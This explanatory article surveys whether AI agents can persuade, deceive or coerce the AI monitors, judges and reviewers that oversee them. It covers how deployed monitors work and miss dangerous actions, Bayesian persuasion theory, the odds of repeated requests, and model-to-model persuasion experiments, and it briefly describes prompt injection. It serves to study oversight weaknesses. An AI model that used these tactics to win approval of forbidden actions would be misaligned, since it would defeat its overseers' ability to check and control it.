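# Can AI systems persuade the AI monitors and judges that oversee them?

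## AI overseers and how the systems they check can influence them

An AI overseer is an AI system that checks the work of another AI system and can approve, reject or score it, or flag it for a person. Developers came to rely on overseers once language models, the systems behind chatbots, began to work as agents that write and run code, browse the web and change files, sometimes for hours, with little supervision. An agent may need permission for dozens or hundreds of steps in a day, and increasingly another model grants or refuses it. Many overseers also read what the agent writes, which gives the agent a way to influence the verdict.

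### Why AI systems check other AI systems

People check AI actions poorly when they have many to review. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of poor checking. The company therefore hired 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while an automated check stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more earlier requests, whereas session length did not affect the automated check.

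Anthropic sells the product, and the testers had less at stake than a developer working on a real project, but those two facts are unlikely to explain such a wide gap. However, the study measured attention, and nobody in it tried to persuade the testers or the automated check to approve anything.

OpenAI has made the same trade-off in Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI reported on its alignment blog that Codex stops for a human about 200 times less often with the Auto-review setting on than under manual approval. For agents working inside the company, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that come before any human response: probes of the model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigating agent, and a further stage of automated investigation.

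AI systems are used as overseers partly because models produce so much work, and partly because some of it, such as long proofs or large changes to unfamiliar code, is too difficult for even a careful human reviewer with plenty of time. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that let a weaker overseer, human or machine, reliably check a stronger system. One proposal is debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a judge. Cost also favors weaker overseers, since a company that checks every action will want a cheap checker. When Anthropic published *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the automated check ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model than the Claude Opus models that the same product offers for coding. If the stronger system can also talk to the weaker one, the check works only as long as the weaker one can tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive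 one.

### Monitors, judges and reviewers

A monitor watches an agent's actions while it works and flags or blocks some of them. One example is the automated check in Claude Code. Reading a file or editing one inside the project folder needs no review, but riskier actions, such as most shell commands and changes outside the project, go to the monitor before they run. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment that errs towards blocking, and reasons through the case only if that first pass flags the action. In an example from Anthropic, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning disused lines of work in a code repository. The agent looked up the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete them. Under its rules, the monitor should block this command because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only local copies.

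A judge reads what others wrote and scores it or picks a winner. Anthropic used one to compare automated with manual approval. A model reread coding sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged. It scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Overwriting a scratch file rated 0 for harm, deleting rows from a live database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10. Among the flagged sessions, Anthropic found serious harm (7 or above) that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated approval. This kind of judge doesn't block actions, but its scores were part of the case for a new default on most paid plans, and their accuracy depends on how well it read the sessions.

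A reviewer is a fellow agent that reads shared work. Software teams have long asked a colleague to read each change before merging it into the shared code, and at OpenAI an AI reviewer now reads every change. OpenAI trained it to review code and gave it tools to search the whole codebase and run code. The company accepted slightly more missed bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many.

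Agents can also influence each other's work without having the power to approve it. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, had pairs of research agents work on the same problem with a shared forum, leaderboard and file space. Neither agent had authority over the other, but a post by one could change what the other tried next. This kind of influence changes the direction of an agent's work, so it can't be measured by counting wrong approvals.

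### How a conversation enters the next decision

A language model does not remember a conversation from one message to the next. Before each reply, software gives it the text of the conversation so far, and the model writes its next message from that text. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, tells them to send the full history with each request by default. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each request as "independent and stateless". Both companies can also store the conversation, but this only saves developers from resending it. OpenAI still counts the earlier text as input to every new reply and charges for it.

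A developer can also write the model's side of the conversation, because the model depends completely on this text. In an example exchange in Anthropic's guide, the developer has written Claude's opening greeting, and Claude continues from there.

If an AI reviewer rejects a piece of code and the agent that wrote it objects, the reviewer rereads its rules, the code, its own rejection and the objection, then decides again. Its earlier verdict constrains the new decision only as part of the text it reads. In the oversight experiments that Smith and colleagues ran, the requesting agent spoke first and the two sides exchanged at most eight messages in total. By the overseer's last possible decision, its input held four messages from the requesting agent and three of its own. The proposal and the policy were the same as at the start, but the overseer was now reading more text from the agent, which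 had an interest in the answer.

The context window, which is the most text a model can take in and produce in a single request, limits this process. When a conversation exceeds this limit, developers have to cut or condense the history, and their choices determine what the overseer can still see.

Developers can also hide the agent's prose from the monitor at the outset. Claude Code's monitor, a classifier, sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's prose "so the agent can't talk the classifier into making a bad call." The two still have a limited exchange, because a blocked agent receives the reason for the block and may try another route. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the system brings in a human. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewing agent in Codex also returns a rationale with its decision, and after a refusal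 the working agent must find a safer path or ask the user.

### Persuasion, deception, coercion and manipulation

People worried that an AI might talk its way past a guard before any of these products existed. Some had proposed sealing an advanced AI off from everything except a text channel. In response, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played such an AI in two private online chats in 2002, and both human gatekeepers agreed to let it out. Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret and called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Researchers can now give an AI gatekeeper, unlike a human one, the same request thousands of times and measure how often it gives way and to what.

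An AI system can influence its AI overseer in several ways, and these need to be distinguished. For example, an agent might submit code with a security flaw to a reviewer whose policy forbids such flaws. The agent, which tries to change the reviewer's decision, is called the persuader, and the reviewer is called the target. Smith and colleagues classify the persuader's actions by how they affect the target's decision-making.

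Persuasion uses arguments or framing, without lies or threats, to change what the target does. For example, an agent might argue to its reviewer that the risk of an action is small compared with the harm from delaying it. If the reviewer approves the action, it does so because approval now seems the better choice.

Deception changes what the target does by making it believe something false, for instance that a security test passed when it failed. Smith and colleagues point out that this takes different skills from persuasion. A deceiver has to work out what the target cannot check and keep a false story consistent over several messages.

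Coercion changes what the target does by threatening or imposing penalties. Smith and colleagues leave open whether an AI agent can experience harm, but they argue that another agent can still coerce it by interfering with its tasks, the tools it depends on and its performance measures. Coercion can also be combined with other kinds of influence. For example, a threat may work better when it comes with a justification that makes giving in look reasonable.

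Manipulation is harder to define. Broadly, it is influence that gets around the target's reasoning, and it can include both deception and coercion. Philosophers usually define it more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes that most writers distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion, and it sorts their accounts roughly into those based on bypassing reason, on trickery and on pressure. Each has trouble with ordinary cases. For example, defining manipulation as hidden influence excludes nagging and guilt trips, because their targets notice them.

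Papers on AI also disagree about how to define persuasion, manipulation and deception. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) distinguishes coercion, which is open, from manipulation, which is hidden. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses "persuasion" for any influence on belief or behaviour, and treats manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion and deception as a kind of manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) reviews definitions based on incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and finds no consensus. Smith and colleagues would class a lie that wins an approval as deception but not persuasion, while under the 2026 definitions it is deception, manipulation and persuasion. Two studies that report a "persuasion" rate may therefore have counted different things.

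Prompt injection is a separate danger from persuasion. Anthropic uses the term for instructions planted in a file, web page or tool output that redirect an agent from its user's task to an attacker's. For example, a web page might include a line telling any AI that reads it to send out the user's passwords. The line doesn't have to give a reason, because it works if the model mistakes text it is reading for an instruction it should obey. A persuader openly takes part in the conversation and asks for a decision. Multi-turn attacks on chatbots, which try to get past a model's trained refusals over several messages, are closer to persuasion, but they have to overcome the model's own reluctance rather than a policy it applies to someone else's work.

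An overseer may be right to change its decision. In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic's own staff, the Claude Code monitor blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, or roughly 40 needless refusals. If the monitor blocks a deletion and the user correctly explains that the files are theirs to delete, it should allow the deletion. Smith and colleagues similarly say that agents' influence on one another is often benign, as when one corrects another's behaviour. A test that counted every changed decision as a failure would give the best score to an overseer that never changed its decisions, even when they were wrong.

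### The question and how to measure it

Setting corrections aside, the question is whether a conversation makes an overseer more likely to approve what it should reject under its own rules.

An overseer's decisions are judged against its own rules. A privacy reviewer fails if it approves a proposal that its privacy policy forbids, even if no harm follows. This standard avoids counting cases where the overseer was right to change its decision, provided that the experimenters choose proposals with real grounds for rejection. It also makes an approval rate alone a poor measure of failure. OpenAI reports that Auto-review approves around 99% of the actions that reach it, but whether that is alarming depends on how many of those actions are dangerous.

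Showing that persuasion raises an overseer's error rate requires a comparison, because overseers also make mistakes when nobody is trying to influence them. Anthropic tested the Claude Code monitor on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, and it let through 17% of them, about nine. In most of the misses that the company examined, the monitor had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The agent's arguments played no part, because the monitor never saw the agent's prose.

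The baseline rate is how often an outcome occurs when nobody tries to influence the target. Readers need it to interpret any change in the outcome. Suppose an agent submits a forbidden proposal 100 times without arguing for it, and the overseer approves it 10 times. In another 100 runs the agent argues its case, and the overseer approves 30 times. The approval rate has risen from a baseline of 10% to 30%, an increase of 20 percentage points (the difference between the two percentages). The rate has also tripled, so the same result could be reported as "up 200%", which sounds more alarming. A rise from 70% to 90% is also 20 points, but in that case the overseer was already failing to block most forbidden proposals when the agent made no argument.

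Longer conversations also give the overseer more chances to make a mistake. Suppose an overseer approves a forbidden proposal 10% of the time at random, whatever anyone tells it. If an agent can submit the proposal four times and needs only one approval, its chance of success is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, a rise of 24 percentage points without any persuasion. A real overseer would read its own earlier refusals and might stick to them, so the true figure could be well below 34%, but the effect is still large enough to matter. In the experiments by Smith and colleagues, baseline runs ended at the overseer's first decision, while influence runs continued after a rejection. The researchers acknowledge that their estimates include the benefit of the extra chances. A stricter comparison would let the agent in the baseline runs resubmit just as often, without arguing.

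## What theory says about a judge who must listen to a stronger party

An overseer that reasons perfectly and is never lied to can still approve many bad proposals if the agent seeking approval also chooses the evidence. Economists worked this out for people long before developers used language models as overseers. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked whether a persuader can change someone's action by controlling what she learns, even when she knows what the persuader is doing and why. "Bayesian" refers to Bayes's rule, the formula for how far evidence should change a belief. Their main example is a prosecutor facing a judge.

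### A prosecutor who chooses the evidence

The judge thinks convicting an innocent person is as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts whenever she thinks the chance of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but he must by law report the full result.

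Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because a 30% chance of guilt is too low for a conviction. After a perfect investigation, she convicts the guilty 30%. The prosecutor gets more convictions with a test that flags every guilty defendant and also flags each innocent one with probability 3/7.

Out of 100 defendants, the test flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows how the test works, so she knows that a flagged defendant has exactly a 50% chance of being guilty. The model assumes that she convicts when the two options are equally good, though a slightly more accurate test would remove the tie. She therefore convicts everyone who is flagged and acquits the other 40. The prosecutor has reported every result truthfully, yet the judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty.

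The judge gains nothing from this test. She is right in 70 cases out of 100, as she would be if she acquitted everyone, but her 30 errors are now wrongful convictions instead of wrongful acquittals.

The prosecutor can't get convictions in more than 60% of cases. Evidence can move the judge's belief up or down in a particular case, but by Bayes's rule, her belief averaged over all possible results must equal her starting belief. Here the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. She convicts only if her belief is at least 0.5, so convictions in more than 60% of cases would push the average above 0.3. More generally, if her starting belief is m and she needs a belief of at least t to convict, where t is higher than m, the conviction rate can't exceed m/t.

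The same limit applies to an AI reviewer. Suppose that 30% of an agent's code changes are safe, and that the reviewer approves any change it considers at least 50% likely to be safe. An agent that chose which tests to run and reported the results honestly could get 600 of every 1,000 changes approved, and 300 of those would be unsafe. If the reviewer instead required 95% confidence, the agent could get at most 316 approved, of which about 16 would be unsafe. The stricter threshold prevents most of the unsafe approvals, and it doesn't have to block any safe changes if the agent supplies good enough evidence.

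Kamenica and Gentzkow also showed that a persuader benefits from choosing the evidence if the other party would not already do what the persuader wants and a small change in belief would not change the decision. Most approvals meet these conditions. For example, a reviewer rejects a change that it thinks is 30% likely to be safe, and would also reject it at 10%, so unfavourable test results leave the agent no worse off.

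### What the prosecutor has to know and promise

The example depends on the judge being able to trust the report. If the prosecutor could announce any result, he would always announce a flag, and the judge would realise that flags meant nothing and acquit everyone. A rational overseer would likewise ignore claims it cannot check from an agent that always wants approval. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other rules of communication would let the persuader gain more than theirs do, so the 60% limit also holds for prosecutors who can lie or stay silent, if the judge is rational.

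A persuader can sometimes do as well with a partly trusted report as with a fully trusted one. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* considers a political leader who wants a firm to invest. The central bank's report usually follows an agreed method, but with some probability the bank releases whatever message the leader chooses, and the firm can't tell which has happened. If the prosecutor could likewise replace the test result in up to 3/7 of cases (about 43%), without the judge being able to tell, he could still reach a 60% conviction rate by ordering a more accurate test to compensate. If he could replace it more often than that, even a perfect test would not make a reported flag convincing, and the conviction rate would fall to zero.

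The prosecutor must also know the judge's threshold. Robertson gave the judge in this example an aversion to losses and found that persuasion becomes impossible if the prosecutor underestimates that aversion, because the best test produces only just enough evidence to convict. If the judge actually required a 60% chance of guilt, a test designed for 50% would never lead to a conviction. Misjudging the judge's starting belief has a similar effect, and *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who doesn't know it. If only 20% of defendants were guilty and the judge knew this, a flag from the original test would raise her belief to about 37%, and she would acquit. A persuader who is unsure of either number has to supply stronger evidence than the theory's best test provides, which helps the judge.

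The prosecutor also controls all the evidence. If the judge could order a perfect test of her own, she would convict only the guilty. An AI reviewer that can search the code and run its own tests is closer to that position than a reviewer that reads only what the agent submits.

In this theory, the limit of m/t holds for any number of messages, even if the prosecutor can stop as soon as the judge is willing to convict. If an overseer becomes steadily more likely to approve forbidden proposals as a conversation goes on, and its approval rate exceeds this limit, it is giving the agent's messages more weight than a rational judge would.

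### Language models trained as persuaders

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used this theory to build environments in which language models could practise persuasion. The claims came from four collections of human arguments, including a debate website and a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. One model, the sender, argued for a claim to a second model, the receiver, which stated its position on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The sender's gain was how many points the receiver moved towards the claim. The sender had either one round or three to persuade the receiver.

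The strongest sender, DeepSeek-R1, moved Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, by an average of 0.23 points in one round and 1.27 points over three rounds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet moved it by 0.14 and 1.04 points, and GPT-4o by 0.06 and 0.62. These models date from 2024 or early 2025 and are much weaker than current ones.

Cheng and You then trained an even smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The reward was the sender's gain, and the receiver, Llama-3.1-8B, stayed the same throughout. They tested the trained sender against this receiver and two others that were not used in training. The table gives average gains in points for one of their two training algorithms. The other produced similar results.

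| Receiver | One round, before training | One round, after training | Three rounds, before training | Three rounds, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (used in training) | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.21 | 1.45 | 1.34 | 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Training helped against all three receivers, so the sender had learned more than the quirks of one model. But the improvements were small, at most a third of a point, and the choice of receiver mattered far more. With three rounds, the untrained 3B model moved Mistral-7B further than DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama-3.1-8B.

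Some of that movement may not be persuasion. The main results include no control in which the receiver states its position again without hearing an argument. A control would be especially useful for Mistral-7B, which moved by more than a point after one message from a small, untrained sender. The difference between trained and untrained senders is better evidence of persuasion, because any drift in the receiver's answers should affect the results for both.

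The receivers also departed from the theory. Suppose a rational receiver, with starting beliefs that are right on average, reports its average belief rounded to the nearest point. Persuasion can't shift its belief on average, so any average gain must come from rounding, which can add up to half a point at the start and half a point at the end. DeepSeek-R1's average gain of 1.27 points exceeds this one-point limit. Either the receiver gave the arguments too much weight, or its starting beliefs were systematically too low and the arguments supplied facts it lacked. Cheng and You acknowledge that language models are not fully rational, as the theory assumes. But they asked 45 people to assess 149 of the conversations, and found that the receiver generally changed its position in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount.

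The main result for oversight is that ordinary training can make a model better at changing another model's position when the reward depends on doing so. An agent that is rewarded whenever a reviewer approves its work has a similar incentive, even if nobody intends to train a persuader. However, the claims in this study were matters of opinion and the receivers had no policy to apply, so a change in position was not an error in the way that approving a forbidden proposal is.

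### Asking again

If an overseer wrongly approves a forbidden proposal with probability p each time, it refuses n independent requests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one wrong approval is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For the agent in the earlier example, which submits its proposal four times, a 5% error rate means that repetition alone, without any persuasion, raises the chance of approval from 5% to 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%.

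| Wrong approvals per request | 1 request | 4 requests | 20 requests | 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3.9% | 18.2% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 5% | 18.5% | 64.2% | 99.4% |

An overseer that is wrong only once in a hundred requests is unreliable against an agent that can ask a hundred times, which is one reason to limit how many times an agent can ask.

The formula assumes that the requests are independent, but requests about the same proposal rarely are. They might be if the overseer saw each one with no record of the others and its errors were random. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same input can produce different verdicts.

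One reason is that some proposals are harder to judge than others. An overseer might have a 5% error rate because it always misses one kind of security flaw, found in 5% of the proposals, and catches everything else. Asking again would then achieve nothing, because the agent would succeed either on the first request or never. The success rate after four requests would still be 5%. In a less extreme case, half the proposals might have a 10% chance of approval per request and the other half none. The average is again 5%, but the success rate after four requests is 17.2%. Differences between proposals always make the success rate after repeated requests lower than the formula gives.

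The overseer's memory can raise or lower the figure. The figure falls if the overseer sticks to its earlier refusals, and rises if the overseer gives way to pressure or treats continued objections as a sign that it was wrong. The theory doesn't determine which effect is larger, and the answer may differ between models.

An agent can also learn from a refusal, which raises its chance of eventually getting approval. If the overseer gives a reason, the agent can answer the objection or change the proposal so that the flaw is harder to see. Suppose the chance of approval is 5% on the first request and rises after each refusal, to 10%, 15% and then 20%. The chance of at least one approval over the four requests is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80, or 41.9%.

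Suppose that an agent makes four requests for each proposal, and each request has a 5% chance of approval when considered alone. The overall success rate must then lie between 5%, if the overseer's errors all fall on the same proposals, and 20%, if they never fall on the same proposal. A success rate of 30% would therefore mean that later requests were individually more likely to succeed than the first. Better arguments could be the cause, but so could revised proposals or the overseer giving way to repetition. A baseline in which the agent resubmits without arguing would help to separate these causes.

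### Questions that a stronger party cannot bluff its way through

A weak overseer can sometimes check a much stronger party's answer without trusting that party. The simplest case is a problem whose answer is hard to find but easy to check. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300. But given a list of 300 names, a computer can check all 44,850 pairs almost instantly. The result doesn't depend on the skill or honesty of whoever produced the list, or on any argument that comes with it.

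Other claims have no known short proof of this kind. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one produces the other. Supplying the relabelling proves that two graphs are isomorphic. Proving that they are not isomorphic is harder, because the proof has to rule out every possible relabelling. Even the algorithm in *Deterministic $n^{O(\log n)}$ Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions* (2026) has a running time that grows faster than any fixed power of the number of points.

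A judge can get around this difficulty by asking questions, as Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (1991). They used an interactive proof, in which a weak verifier questions a prover that may have unlimited computing power and may be dishonest. Suppose the prover claims that graphs A and B are not isomorphic. The verifier secretly picks one of the two by coin toss, randomly shuffles the labels on its points and sends the shuffled graph to the prover. The prover must then say which graph it came from.

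Suppose A is a ring of six points and B is a pair of separate triangles. Both have six points and six lines, but shuffling the labels can't turn one into the other. A prover that receives a shuffled ring can always tell that it came from A. An all-powerful prover can do the same for any two graphs that differ in more than their labels, however large, so it answers every question correctly.

If the claim is false and the graphs are isomorphic, a shuffled copy of A looks exactly like a shuffled copy of B. The shuffled graph contains no information about the coin toss, so even an all-powerful prover can only guess, and it is right half the time. Its chance of guessing correctly in all k independent rounds is 2⁻ᵏ, which is about one in a thousand after 10 rounds and one in a million after 20. More rounds help the verifier because the prover must succeed in every one, whereas in the repeated-asking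 problem they help the dishonest party because it needs only one success.

Interactive proofs work for far more than graph problems. Fortnow (2026) notes in *Open No More* that the problems with interactive proofs are exactly those in a class called PSPACE. Roughly, these are the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A verifier with little time can therefore check answers it could not have worked out alone. This result helped inspire debate as an oversight method.

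The graph protocol is safe because the verifier sets the questions and already knows the answers. The coin toss has to stay private, since a prover that could see it would answer correctly every time. The verifier also follows a fixed procedure, comparing the prover's answer with the coin toss and ignoring anything else the prover writes. In the prosecutor example, by contrast, the party that wants a particular verdict designs the test.

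Most of an overseer's judgements lack this structure. A privacy reviewer might have to decide whether a plan to share customer data is "necessary" for a stated purpose. It has no set of questions with known answers that an agent could get right only if the plan were necessary. The reviewer can ask the agent for reasons, but then it has to judge those reasons too, and a stronger agent may be able to produce convincing ones for either side. An agent might also persuade a language model acting as verifier to depart from the procedure, for example by accepting an excuse for a wrong answer.

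Software testing comes closer, because a reviewer can choose secret test inputs and check the results. But a prover making a false claim about graphs has a 50% chance of failing each round, whereas a false claim about code may fail on very few inputs. If a program misbehaves on 1% of inputs, 300 random tests will expose it about 95% of the time. If an agent has hidden a flaw that only one input in a billion triggers, a million random tests will miss it 99.9% of the time.

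Formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program or theorem is correct, removes the need to sample. But someone still has to translate the original claim into formal language. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, points out that if people make a mistake in this translation, the proof checker Lean can verify a different theorem from the one they intended. An agent that supplied both a program and its formal specification could produce a valid proof of the wrong property. The overseer would still have to decide whether the specification matched what the user wanted, and the agent could try to influence that decision.

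## Experiments on how models change each other's beliefs in conversation

The theory describes how far evidence should move a rational judge, while experiments measure how far one language model's arguments actually move another. In most of these experiments, researchers ask the target model for its view, let another model argue with it, and ask again. In this work, a "belief" is the answer the target gives or the action it chooses, and researchers mostly leave open whether a model believes anything in a deeper sense.

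### A round robin of persuaders and targets

*Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic in all 25 pairings of persuader and target. The target first rated its agreement with a claim from 1 (completely oppose) to 5 (completely support). The persuader then argued for the claim, whatever its own opinion, with one message in the short version and up to four in the long one. The target rated its agreement again during the conversation and at the end. The experiments used 961 claims on contested questions, such as whether shops should be allowed to sell lab-grown meat, and 817 false answers to factual questions.

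Each conversation's score was the share of the possible change that took place. If the rating rose, the score was (final − initial) / (5 − initial), so a target that went from 2 to 4 scored 0.67. A fall counted as negative. This lets researchers compare targets that started from different views, but a target near the top of the scale can get the maximum score of 1 by moving only one point, from 4 to 5.

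Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o were the best persuaders, about 30% more effective than Claude 3 Haiku. The ranking of persuaders stayed much the same across settings, but the ranking of targets changed with the length of the conversation and the type of claim. After a single message about a contested claim, Llama-3.3-70B was the easiest to persuade and GPT-4o was comparatively resistant. In longer conversations, Claude 3 Haiku was the easiest to persuade, and GPT-4o became easier to persuade than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. When the claims were false, the two GPT models were more than 50% more resistant than the next best target. A developer who tested candidate overseers with only one message, or only on matters of opinion, could therefore pick the wrong model.

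Persuaders made most of their gains with their first two arguments. On false claims, some of the gain disappeared when the experimenters reminded the target of the exact claim and asked for its final decision. Bozdag and colleagues explain that the two models had sometimes drifted to a different claim that both could accept, and the target had been reporting its agreement with that claim. In a conversation about whether swallowed watermelon seeds grow in the stomach, for example, one target reported complete support for the statement as a humorous exaggeration that could help with teaching.

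These cases seem to be a minority. Human annotators read 125 of the conversations and judged whether the target agreed, disagreed or was neutral, and their judgement matched the target's own rating 76% of the time. The researchers also asked the models for the same ratings five times to see how much they varied by chance. The ratings were stable for every model except Llama-3.1-8B, one of the five tested. Its starting rating in the conversations matched its most common answer in only 16% of cases, so its results as a target deserve little weight.

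All of these models are now old. In a later round with newer ones, including GPT-4.1, OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini was both the most effective persuader and the hardest to persuade. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran fifteen models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, through nine published persuasion tests, one of them adapted from *Persuade Me if You Can*. The rankings of the models as persuaders varied widely between tests. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. The average rank correlation between tests was 0.25, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

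Refusals explain part of the disagreement between tests. The more capable models often declined to play a con artist or argue for a falsehood, which counted as zero persuasion and lowered the agreement by about a quarter. A low score can therefore mean that a model would not try, and such a model might still persuade a code reviewer if it saw that as ordinary work. Dementaviciute and colleagues used the same target wherever a test needed one, so they did not measure whether newer models are harder to persuade.

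In several of these experiments, the outcome depended more on the target than on the persuader. *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) found that susceptibility varied far more between models than persuasive ability did, and Cheng and You's gains also depended mostly on which model was the target. This is good news for oversight, because the developer chooses the overseer. But the persuaders in these studies were roughly comparable to their targets or only moderately stronger, so the result may not hold for an agent that is far more capable than the model checking it.

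### Ten rounds with GPT-5 and Claude

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured actions as well as opinions. They wrote moral dilemmas based on principles from Michael Sandel's book *Justice*, and chose potentially unsafe requests that one model would help with and another would refuse. Each pair of models, always from different families, discussed 30 dilemmas and 30 requests, three times each.

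In the debate condition, the two models took opposite sides and could argue in any way. In the persuasion condition, one model tried for ten rounds to change the other's beliefs, using one of five techniques from social science: giving information, appealing to norms, appealing to values, encouraging empathy, or citing high-status supporters.

Before and after the conversation, the target chose between two opposing statements and rated its agreement from 0 to 100. The researchers measured behaviour by giving the target a task with a choice of tools or actions, each implying a position. A model asked about veganism, for instance, might have to pick a restaurant. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, then judged which position the action reflected.

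The table gives the percentage of cases in which the target's answer or action changed. The persuasion columns show results for the technique of giving information.

| Target | Stated belief, after debate | Action, after debate | Stated belief, after persuasion | Action, after persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
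| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 24.4% | 19.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 37.8% | 25.0% |

Information was the most effective technique on GPT-5, while empathy worked slightly better on Claude, at 29.3%. Judging by stated beliefs, GPT-5 looks more than twice as easy to persuade as Claude, but the two models changed their actions about equally often. Claude changed its actions more often than its stated beliefs, and a test of an overseer's steadiness that only asked for its opinion would have missed this.

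In tests with GPT-5 and Claude that varied the length of the conversation from two rounds to ten, stated beliefs moved early and then levelled off, while actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer. A short test would therefore understate the effect on a target's behaviour, even if its opinion looked settled.

The size of the effect on actions is less certain, partly because the main results include no control in which the target simply answered twice. The choice of technique made no detectable difference to actions (p = 0.98), as one would expect if many of the changes were random or were errors by the model that judged them. However, the effect grew with the length of the conversation, which is evidence against this explanation, since random changes should be about as common after two rounds as after ten.

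Comparing GPT-5 with Claude is also complicated because models could shift in either direction on safety queries. Geng and colleagues report that Claude often refused these queries, and that its refusals made it more likely to convince the other model that a request was harmful. Some of GPT-5's large shift may therefore have been towards caution. Models also argued only with models from other families, so Claude, unlike GPT-5, never had to argue against a Claude model.

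### Reading without an opponent

Reading alone can also change a model's stated beliefs. In the same study, six models answered 51 survey questions on political issues, such as gun control and plastic bans, before and after reading texts of up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers, Claude Sonnet 4 18.4%, GPT-5 13.5% and GPT-OSS-120B 6.7%, generally towards the politics of the text. When the models instead searched the web and wrote a report on the same subjects, they changed fewer answers, from 1.7% for GPT-5 to 10.8% for Grok 4. Geng and colleagues attribute this to the short excerpts that research agents tend to collect.

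The 1.7% figure is also a rough check on the other results. GPT-5 gave nearly the same political answers after a research task, so random variation in its answers to those questions must be small. Its answers to the moral and safety questions may be less stable, because the researchers looked for topics on which models disagree.

To find out which parts of the texts mattered, the researchers blacked out up to 200 sentences closest in meaning to each survey question. On a smaller set of questions and conservative texts, Grok 4 still changed between 83% and 90% of its answers. The researchers conclude that the general framing of a text affects a model's answers more than particular facts do. But their method finds sentences that are similar in wording or topic, so it could miss a passage that argues for the same position in a different way.

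An overseer that reads an agent's long design document is in a similar position to these models, even if the agent never asks it for anything. It is hard to say how similar, because a design document differs from a political treatise, and a reviewer applying a specific policy has less room to be swayed by tone than a model answering a survey question.

### Reasoning, length and confident conclusions

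Many current models reason at length before they answer, which might make them harder to fool. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, three of which had reasoning that could be switched on and off. On multiple-choice exam questions, a persuader model sent the target model a single message arguing for a particular wrong answer. They used only questions that the target had already answered correctly. On 1,000 contested claims, the persuader tried to shift the target's position by one step, for example from support to neutral.

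Targets adopted the wrong answer less often when their own reasoning was switched on, by 3.4 percentage points on average when the persuader sent only its argument and by 10.4 points when it also sent its reasoning. But sending that reasoning made persuaders more effective, by about 21 points on the exam questions. An overseer that reads an agent's reasoning to check it is therefore also reading more persuasive material.

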